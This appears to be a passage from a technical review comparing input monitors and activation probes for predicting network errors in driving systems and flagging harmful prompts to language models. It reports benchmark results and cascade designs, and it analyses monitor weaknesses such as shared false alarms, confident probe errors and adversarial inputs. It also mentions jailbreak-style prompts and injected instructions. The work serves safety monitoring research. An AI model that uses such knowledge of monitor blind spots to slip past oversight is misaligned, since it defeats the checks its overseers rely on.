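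### Input monitors trained on a network's errors

A team can also avoid the limit by training the input monitor on one network's mistakes, as some robotics teams do. In the example, a classifier trained on A's record of right and wrong answers could learn to recognize E_A and catch all of A's errors. Ferreira and colleagues call this approach introspection.

A monitor trained on A's errors loses much of its independence. If the team replaced A with B, a monitor that recognized E_A perfectly would miss all of B's errors, and all of its alarms would be false until the team retrained it.

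Examples of failure can also be scarce. The CIFAR-10 network got 0.25% of its training images wrong, compared with 6.3% of new ones, so its training set contains few errors for a monitor to learn from. Labeling 10,000 new images would provide about 630 examples of failure, but only about ten for a network that got 0.1% of new images wrong.

### What activations add

A failure predictor could in principle be perfect without reading any activations. If a network involves no randomness, the input x determines every activation and the final answer. The activations h(x) therefore cannot contain a fact about the world that is missing from x. Information theory expresses this as the data processing inequality:

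I(T; h(x)) ≤ I(T; x)

Here T is the fact of interest, such as whether the road is clear, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applies this result to BERT, an early language model, and concludes that BERT's activations contain no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself. It may therefore be unclear how reading activations could help.

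One reason access to the activations can help is that the input contains no information about the network. Whether network A gets an image wrong depends on A's weights as well as on the image. The image is the same whether A or B processes it, but the activations can differ because they also depend on the weights. Somebody with a copy of A's weights could compute all the activations from the image, which is why the inequality still holds for A alone, but a monitor that did this would count as an activation monitor.

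Activations can also make information easier to use. Suppose a network fails when exactly one of two features is present, where x₁ and x₂ are each 1 if the corresponding feature is present and 0 otherwise. One layer has two units, h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁).

| x₁ | x₂ | Network | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 |
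| 0 | 1 | wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear probe can find the failures by adding the activations and flagging any total above 0.5, but no linear rule can find them from the input. Such a rule would compute w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c and flag positive results. Flagging both failures requires w₁ + c and w₂ + c to be positive, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2c, must be positive. Accepting the other two inputs requires c and w₁ + w₂ + c to be zero or less, so their sum, also w₁ + w₂ + 2c, must be zero or less, which contradicts the first requirement.

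The layer loses information because it gives the same activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1), but it makes the failures easier to detect. A more complex input monitor could learn the same rule, but it would probably need more training examples or more computation. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines a measure of information for a learner with limited data and shows that the data processing inequality does not hold for that measure. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to measure how much usable information activations provide beyond a simpler source, such as word identity.

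Many language models choose their words partly at random, and the activations computed during a reply depend on the words already chosen as well as on the prompt. An activation monitor can therefore use information about a particular reply that a prompt filter lacks, although a monitor that reads the reply can use much of it too.

Good results from activations do not prove that the activations provided anything beyond the input. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested methods that use one language model to describe another's activations in words. The tasks asked for facts connected with a text, such as the currency of a country it mentioned. Averaged over six such tasks, the better method was right 64% of the time with the language model Llama 3.1 and 61% with Ministral. Given only the text and the question,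 the same models were right 64% and 68% of the time. The researchers could also reconstruct much of the original text from the activations, so the descriptions may have relied on the text alone.

### Predicting a model's errors from another model

A more direct test compares how well a language model's errors can be predicted from its own activations and from those of a different model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran this test on three models of similar size, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, using three collections of factual questions and two of math problems. For each model, they trained linear probes to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. One probe used that model's own activations, and each of the others used a different model's activations on the same question. The probes on other models were therefore input monitors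 trained on the answering model's errors.

Across all the questions, a model's own activations had no general advantage in predicting its errors. In math, probes on other models did about as well for all three models. On factual questions they did about as well for two, but for the third, Gemma, its own activations predicted errors slightly better. Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside predictor of another model's errors, so they may simply represent questions better.

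Ashuach and colleagues suspected that shared errors were hiding an advantage. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math problems, so signs that a question is hard for Llama also help predict Qwen's errors. This overlap would also raise the limit on how many errors a shared monitor could catch. If two models each got 40% of questions wrong and differed on 20%, they would share three quarters of their errors. A monitor that flagged 40% of the questions could catch up to 87.5% of each model's errors on average.

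The researchers next tested the same probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. On factual questions, each model's own activations now did better than the outside ones, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. For example, closing 5% of the gap from an AUROC of 0.50 would give 0.525. In math, a model's own activations still had no advantage, and on one of the two collections the outside probes did better at most layers.

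Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on a factual question depends on what a particular model can recall, whereas the difficulty of a math problem comes mostly from the problem itself. The results by layer are consistent with this: the factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers, appeared reliably between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network, and then grew. The researchers did not change the activations to test whether they caused the right or wrong answers.

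The 5% figure probably overstates the practical benefit. On the selected questions, a sign that the other model will succeed is also a sign that the monitored model will fail, which puts the outside probes at a disadvantage. A team also cannot select these questions in advance without knowing which model is right. The result is evidence that activations contain information specific to a model, but the test on all the questions better indicates how useful a monitor would be.

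Much of what the probes detected seems to be the question's topic. The researchers replaced each question with a short text that listed only its names and nouns, then trained new probes on the model's activations for that text. On the three factual collections, these probes kept between 54% and 75% of the original probes' advantage over guessing. They kept 76% on one math collection but did no better than guessing on the other, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems.

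### Repeating a conversation with the same model

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested whether a monitor needs the activations from the run that produced an answer, or whether activations from a similar run work equally well. In their main task, a language model read an online post and judged whether its author had been in the wrong. The user's message also contained a hint suggesting one of the two answers. The researchers kept only the cases in which the model gave the suggested answer, and the monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

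The monitor was a small set of extra weights that became active after the conversation ended and could use everything the model had computed up to that point. The researchers trained one version on the original run and three on altered runs. For the altered runs, they reworded the post, pasted the whole conversation into a single message, or added an instruction to the unchanged conversation saying that it was a replay. In each case, the monitor had to predict the model's behavior in the original run. A simpler baseline used only how strongly the model had favored its answer in that run. The table gives the AUROC.

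| What the monitor used | Qwen 3, 14 billion parameters | Qwen 3, 32 billion | Gemma 4, 12 billion | Gemma 4, 31 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Conversation pasted into one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Conversation with replay instruction | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Reworded post | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Strength of the original answer only | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

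The original run gave the best results for every model, but its average advantage over the best altered run was at most 0.014. For the smaller Gemma model, the advantage was about 0.004, which could be due to chance. In a second task, models reviewed code changes that came with an injected instruction to accept them. The original run's advantage was again small, at about 0.01 for each of the two models tested.

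The original run helped more when rewording the post changed whether the hint made a difference, which happened in about 17% of the test cases for the smaller Qwen model. All the monitors did worse on these cases, and the simple baseline's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the others. These were presumably close decisions that a small change in the computation could reverse.

In another test with the smaller Qwen model, monitors read a conversation without a hint and predicted whether adding one would change the model's answer. The monitor trained on the original run again did best, so its advantage did not depend on reading activations from a run in which the hint had influenced the model.

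The figure of 0.014 measures the benefit of using the original run instead of a close copy, not the advantage of an activation monitor over an input monitor. The altered runs all used the same weights and included the model's original answer. A company without access to the weights could not build any of these monitors, and a filter that checks prompts before the model runs would have no answer to read. An input monitor would have less information than any of the altered runs provided, so its disadvantage could be larger than 0.014.

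The outside probes that Ashuach and colleagues tested come closer to pure input monitors, since they used neither the answering model's activations nor its answer when they ran. But they were trained on that model's errors, so they still depended on it. A filter trained without any record of the model's behavior might predict its errors less well.

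## What side-by-side tests show, and how the two can be combined

The experiments on questions and repeated conversations isolated the effect of access to one model's activations. But a team choosing a monitor has to compare complete systems, which also differ in their encoders, training data and scoring rules. In published comparisons of complete systems, neither input monitors nor activation monitors consistently perform better, and the better monitor's advantage often comes from something other than whether it uses inputs or activations.

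### Unfamiliar objects and weather on German streets

Keser and colleagues compared monitors for a network trained on Cityscapes to assign every pixel of a street scene to a class, such as road or pedestrian. Seven existing methods used the network's activations, gradients or outputs. The input monitors did not use the network. They scored features from a separate encoder, with the Cityscapes training images as reference data.

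The monitors had to distinguish new Cityscapes images from four unfamiliar sets. One set showed real road hazards, such as lost cargo. The other three were Cityscapes images altered by adding objects made by an image generator, artificial fog, or artificial rain. The table gives the AUROC for some of the monitors.

| Monitor | What it reads | Real objects | Inserted objects | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
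| Grounding DINO encoder, normalizing flow | Image | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CLIP encoder, Gaussian mixture | Image | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| CLIP encoder, normalizing flow | Image | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| GradNorm | Activations and gradients | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Nearest neighbors | Activations | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Entropy | Outputs | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

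The input monitor in the first row beat or matched every other method on all four sets. Its encoder comes from Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from text descriptions. But this encoder has a different and stronger design than the monitored network. Keser and colleagues picked it because it had done best in their tests of 19 encoders.

The CLIP encoder in the next two rows is a fairer match, because it and the monitored network both use ResNet-50, a standard image network. The CLIP monitors detected inserted objects better than GradNorm did, but GradNorm was better at detecting fog and rain. GradNorm uses gradients, which measure how a small change in each network weight would affect the output. Keser and colleagues suggest that gradients respond strongly to changes across the whole image but weakly to a single inserted object.

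Encoders of the same design can learn different things. Keser and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. With a normalizing flow, it did worse than the CLIP encoder on real objects (0.75 against 0.82) but better on fog (0.93 against 0.86). CLIP's much broader training seems to have helped with objects but not with weather.

The scoring rule also affected performance. When Keser and colleagues kept the Grounding DINO encoder but replaced the flow with similarity to the mean feature vector, the AUROC on inserted objects fell from 0.99 to 0.61. Their comparison with activation monitors did not include a flow or Gaussian mixture fitted to the monitored network's own activations, which might have closed part of the gap. It therefore shows that a good input monitor can beat several established activation monitors, but not that images are a better source of information than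 activations.

Artificial weather also made the task look easier than it is. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the Grounding DINO monitor accepted none of the images with artificial rain, which showed drops on the camera lens. In a separate test on real photographs, it accepted 35% of the rainy scenes, many of which mainly showed wet roads. It did better on real fog, snow and night scenes, accepting between 2% and 8% of them.

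To use such a monitor, a team must also choose a threshold. Keser and colleagues propose setting it with a few familiar and a few unfamiliar images. The choice of threshold does not affect the AUROC figures, but a team preparing for unforeseen conditions may not have suitable unfamiliar images.

### German monitors on Indian roads

The same monitors rejected nearly all images of Indian roads. For several encoders, a threshold that accepted 95% of the German images accepted at most 1% of the Indian ones. This is excellent novelty detection, but in India such a monitor would raise an alarm almost constantly, even when the car's network could handle the road.

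The scores were still useful for ranking the Indian images. Keser and colleagues sorted the images by their familiarity scores from the Grounding DINO monitor, kept only the most familiar, and measured how well three networks trained on Cityscapes did on those. They used mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class by the total area the two cover, then averages over the classes.

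| Indian images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6 | 45.9 | 34.2 |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7 | 46.8 | 35.4 |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.9 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4 | 50.5 | 38.4 |

One monitor that used only the inputs improved the results of all three networks, so unfamiliarity did predict errors to some extent. However, ResNet-50 gained 5.8 points only after the monitor had discarded three quarters of the images.

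Keser and colleagues point out that removing images amounts to assuming a perfectly reliable handover to a perfectly reliable driver. The test also did not include an activation monitor, which might have ranked the images better. The usual threshold would have rejected nearly everything, so a team would need Indian images to find a more suitable threshold.

### Predicting failures in simulated driving

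Some tests of driving systems count failures instead of unfamiliar images. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes SelfOracle, an input monitor that rebuilds camera images with an autoencoder and tracks the reconstruction error over time. In 72 simulations, it predicted 77% of crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds in advance. Its false alarm rate in normal driving was 1%.

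This success may be partly due to how the tests produced failures. The researchers modified the simulator to introduce unexpected driving conditions, so many failures probably occurred on images that also looked unusual. An autoencoder would have more trouble detecting a failure if the car left the road in ordinary conditions.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) uses SelfOracle as a baseline alongside ThirdEye, a monitor that needs access to the driving network. ThirdEye computes attention maps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced the network, and scores each map by either its average value or an autoencoder's error in reconstructing it. The second version is close to SelfOracle's method, but it could detect, for example, that the network has started to steer by a shadow in an otherwise ordinary image.

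*Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) compares two versions of a monitor that predicts the steering errors of a network called PilotNet. One was trained on camera images and the other on saliency maps, which, like attention maps, highlight what influenced the network. The version trained on saliency maps predicted the errors more accurately and was better at identifying those large enough to require a driver to take over.

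Both versions learned from the same network's errors, so this comparison tests the effect of access more closely than the one on Cityscapes. A large enough image-based monitor might have learned to predict what PilotNet responds to, but the maps supplied this information directly.

### Rankings that change with the test

A monitor can detect one kind of change well and fail on another. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for comparing monitors and uses it to test 19 scoring methods on a network trained on MNIST digits. GradNorm detected random noise best, with an AUROC of 0.89. On digits with inverted colors its AUROC was 0.00, so it rated practically every inverted digit as more normal than the ordinary ones. The Mahalanobis distance scored 1.00 on inverted digits but only 0.66 on noise.

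An average over several tests therefore depends on which tests the researchers include. If Keser and colleagues had used only fog and rain, GradNorm would have looked almost as good as the best input monitor, but if they had used only inserted objects, it would have looked worse than guessing.

Schotschneider and colleagues summarize the field in a table of tick marks. Input monitors get one tick for each of three problems: errors on familiar data, errors on unfamiliar data and deliberate attacks. Activation monitors get three ticks for errors on unfamiliar data and two for each of the other problems. The paper does not define what an extra tick means, and the table contains no measured scores, so the ticks do not rank the monitors.

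The methods behind the ticks would also be hard to compare. The section on input monitors describes only two methods, both tested on small images such as handwritten digits, and one of them requires the monitored network's outputs. The activation monitors, however, include methods for detecting objects in street scenes. The ticks are at most a judgment of how well published methods cover each problem.

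People can deceive both kinds of monitor, and Ferreira and colleagues warn that inputs designed to make a network fail are likely to fool general-purpose monitors too.

### Single prompts to a language model

In 2025, Oldfield and colleagues compared their probes on Gemma 3 with language models that read only the user's prompt. The probes read activations from one layer of the 27-billion-parameter version. They tested both methods on about 1,700 prompts from WildGuardMix, a collection with many prompts written to get around safeguards.

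| Monitor | What it reads | Parameters | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations | 5,377 | 86.9 |
| Probe with products of activations | Activations | 1.4 million | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | Prompt | About 8 billion (rough estimate) | 86.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Prompt | About 8 billion (rough estimate) | 83.2 |
| o3-mini | Prompt | Unknown | 82.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Prompt | 8 billion | 76.9 |
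| ShieldGemma | Prompt | 2.6 billion | 69.9 |

The linear probe did about as well as GPT-4o mini with a tiny fraction of the parameters, although it also relied on computation by the 27-billion-parameter model it monitored. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, both built specifically to check content for safety, did worst.

The probes had a large advantage in this test because they were trained on WildGuardMix's own training examples, while the text monitors received no training on that collection. Oldfield and colleagues gave the general-purpose models a written description of harmful requests but did not try to optimize it. Part of the difference may therefore reflect how well each monitor was fitted to the collection's rules.

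The probes' results on other collections suggest that these rules matter a lot. On ToxicChat, where about 7% of prompts are labeled toxic, the linear probe caught 79% of the toxic prompts, but about two thirds of its alarms were false. Its F1 was 46.3, compared with 57.7 for the probe with products of activations. Oldfield and colleagues attribute much of this to different standards. For example, "Show me some bikini wallpapers" is labeled harmless in ToxicChat, but the probes flagged it.

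It would be fairer to compare a text classifier and a probe trained on the same examples. Wang and colleagues did this in their work on wording shortcuts, and their word-count classifier nearly matched the probes on familiar datasets. A more capable text classifier trained on WildGuardMix might therefore match or outperform the probe.

### Long conversations about hacking

Alfano and colleagues compared their Iris Cyber Probe with three general-purpose language models used as text monitors. The probe reads the activations of Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters. The text monitors read both the users' requests and Beam's replies, so they are not input monitors in this test.

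The test data contained 6,282 conversations divided into labeled sections. Each text monitor received a description of the rules and rated every section from 0 to 100, taking the earlier conversation into account. The researchers limited the probe and each text monitor to flagging at most 5% of the harmless conversations in the validation data. The table shows the shares each monitor flagged in the test data.

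| Monitor | Harmful sections | Harmless sections | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.6% | 5.1% | 90.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.0% | 3.5% | 85.8% | 4.8% |

The probe was much better at finding the harmful sections, but only slightly better than Kimi K3 at recognizing that a conversation contained harm somewhere. It also flagged more harmless sections, but that explains at most part of its lead, because it still ranked sections better than the text monitors when the researchers considered only false alarm rates below 10%.

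Much of the difference came from Beam's replies, where the probe detected 92.4% of the harmful sections and Kimi K3 detected 67.5%. In users' requests, the probe detected 94.7% and Kimi K3 detected 84.9%. A monitor that reads only requests cannot use the replies.

The probe again had an advantage from training, because its training labels came from the same process as the test labels, while each text monitor had to judge a section in a single step without special training. Alfano and colleagues also looked at some of the supposedly harmless sections that the probe had flagged in harmful conversations, and thought that many were harmful. If so, the probe's actual false alarm rate is lower than the one in the table.

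In another test, Alfano and colleagues used 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless requests about cybersecurity, each without a reply. Here the text monitors did work as input monitors. The probe had an AUROC of 0.962, slightly higher than the 0.957 of GLM-5.3 Flash, the best text monitor on this measure. At the strictest threshold setting, the probe caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 15 of the harmless ones, while GLM-5.3 Flash caught 62.2% and flagged two harmless ones.

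The exact ratio is uncertain because there were so few false alarms, but all three text monitors ranked requests better than the probe at false alarm rates below 10%, the range that matters most when harmful requests are rare.

The text monitors also raised fewer false alarms than the probe on 3,217 harmless programming sessions. At the less strict setting, they flagged at most 0.09% of the sessions, while the probe flagged 0.56%. However, the probe had many more chances to raise a false alarm because it scored every token, while the text monitors scored whole sessions.

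### A probe followed by a text classifier

A team can use these different strengths in a cascade. The first monitor, usually the probe because it takes less compute, checks every input and passes suspicious ones to the second, which decides whether to raise an alarm.

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. A probe catches 95% of the harmful inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It therefore passes on

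0.95 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 999,000 = 950 + 49,950 = 50,900 inputs

A text classifier then checks these 50,900 inputs. If it flags 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones, it raises 855 true alarms and about 500 false ones.

| System | Inputs the text classifier reads | Harmful inputs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0 | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
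| Text classifier alone | 1,000,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Cascade | 50,900 | 855 | 500 | 63% |

Compared with the text classifier alone, the cascade misses 45 more harmful inputs, for a total of 145, but raises about 95% fewer false alarms and runs the text classifier on about 95% fewer inputs. If that is too many missed inputs, the team can lower the probe's threshold, which sends more inputs to the text classifier.

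### Errors that both monitors make

The estimate of 500 false alarms assumes that the two monitors' errors are independent. The text classifier wrongly flags 1% of all harmless inputs, but here it receives only inputs that the probe has already flagged, and it may wrongly flag more than 1% of the harmless ones among them.

Both monitors might, for example, react to the word "kill" in questions about stopping a computer process. Suppose 5,000 harmless inputs contain such wording and both monitors flag all of them. These are only 0.5% of the harmless inputs, so each monitor's overall false alarm rate can stay the same. If the rest of their errors are independent, the cascade raises about 5,200 false alarms instead of 500, and the share of alarms that are justified falls from 63% to about 14%.

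In the cascade, by contrast, more overlap between the two monitors' misses means fewer misses overall. The probe misses 50 harmful inputs, and the text classifier would miss 100 if it read everything. If the probe's 50 misses are all among those 100, the cascade misses 100 inputs and catches 900, compared with 855 if the misses are independent. If the two monitors miss entirely different inputs, the cascade misses 150 and catches 850.

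A team could instead raise an alarm when either monitor flags an input. This rule catches more harmful inputs but also includes both monitors' false alarms. The table compares the case where the monitors' errors are independent with the case where they overlap as much as possible, keeping each monitor's overall error rates the same.

| Rule | Errors | Harmful inputs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
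| Both must flag (the cascade) | Independent | 855 | 500 |
| Both must flag (the cascade) | Greatest overlap | 900 | 9,990 |
| Either can flag | Independent | 995 | 59,440 |
| Either can flag | Greatest overlap | 950 | 49,950 |

A cascade loses its main benefit when both monitors raise the same false alarms, and letting either monitor raise an alarm loses its main benefit when both miss the same cases. Training the monitors on the same labels makes both problems more likely, because they can learn the same labeling mistakes.

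To find out how a cascade will perform, a team has to measure the text classifier on inputs that the probe has flagged. Measuring it on ordinary traffic would give the 1% rate and not show the overlap. The probe's misses are harder to measure. In the example, 50 of the 949,100 inputs the probe accepts are harmful, or about one in 19,000, so a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain one harmful input or none. The team can get a better estimate by testing the probe on a separate set of known harmful inputs, provided these resemble the harmful inputs in real use.

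### Cascades in use

Developers already use cascades to check language models. According to Alfano and colleagues, probes alone have usually been less accurate than language-model classifiers, so developers often add such a classifier as a second stage. Alfano and colleagues cite the work on Gemini by Kramár and colleagues and the Anthropic system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

Anthropic's system, which examines replies as well as prompts, needed about one-eighth as much computation when its first check used a probe instead of a lightweight separate classifier. The system refused 0.05% of queries, so false alarms affected at most one query in 2,000, whereas the cascade in the worked example flags 0.14% of inputs. But the refusal rate does not measure how many harmful queries the system misses.

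Some cascades send only uncertain cases to the second stage. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) combines probes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 with monitors that need more computing. Oldfield and colleagues describe this as a cascade in which an external language model reads the inputs whose classification by the probe is uncertain, and report that it saves a lot of computing.

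In such a system, the probe might accept inputs with a score below 0.2, flag those above 0.8 and pass the rest to the second stage. If most scores are close to 0 or 1, this takes less work than reviewing every suspicious input. But the second stage cannot correct the probe's confident mistakes. If the probe gives "How to kill a Python process" a score of 0.95, the system raises a false alarm that a text classifier might have prevented.

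Oldfield and colleagues also built a cascade within a single probe. It first computes the linear score and stops if the resulting probability is clearly high or low. Otherwise, it adds products of two activations, then of three, and so on up to five. With suitable cutoffs, the cascade often worked as well as computing every term for every prompt, while using only slightly more parameters on average than the linear probe. It needs no second language model, but all its stages use the same activations, so they cannot recover information that the chosen layer has lost.

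### Combining monitors in a car

For the road classifier, an input monitor could watch for unfamiliar conditions while an activation monitor watches for likely mistakes on familiar roads. Letting either one raise an alarm would cover both problems but cause more false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 5% of the images that the network handles correctly, and these errors are independent, the car gets false alarms on 9.75% of those images. To keep the total near 5%, the team has to reduce each monitor's rate to about 2.5%, which makes each monitor miss more real problems.

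The earlier examples show why neither simple rule for combining the monitors is enough. The brightness monitor raises false alarms on nearly all night images. Suppose the activation monitor accepts these images, but also accepts the dark daytime images from the faulty camera. If either monitor can raise an alarm, nearly all the false alarms at night remain. If both must agree, those false alarms disappear, but so do the justified alarms about the camera.

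A meta-model, which learns from examples how to combine several monitors' scores, can use more flexible rules. Schotschneider and colleagues describe one for traffic-sign recognition that combines evidence of deliberate alteration, confidence scores and saliency maps. For the road classifier, a meta-model that also received the time of day could learn to ignore darkness at night but treat it as a warning at noon. It would need labeled examples of both, and a team that trained it before any camera had failed might have no examples of darkness at noon.
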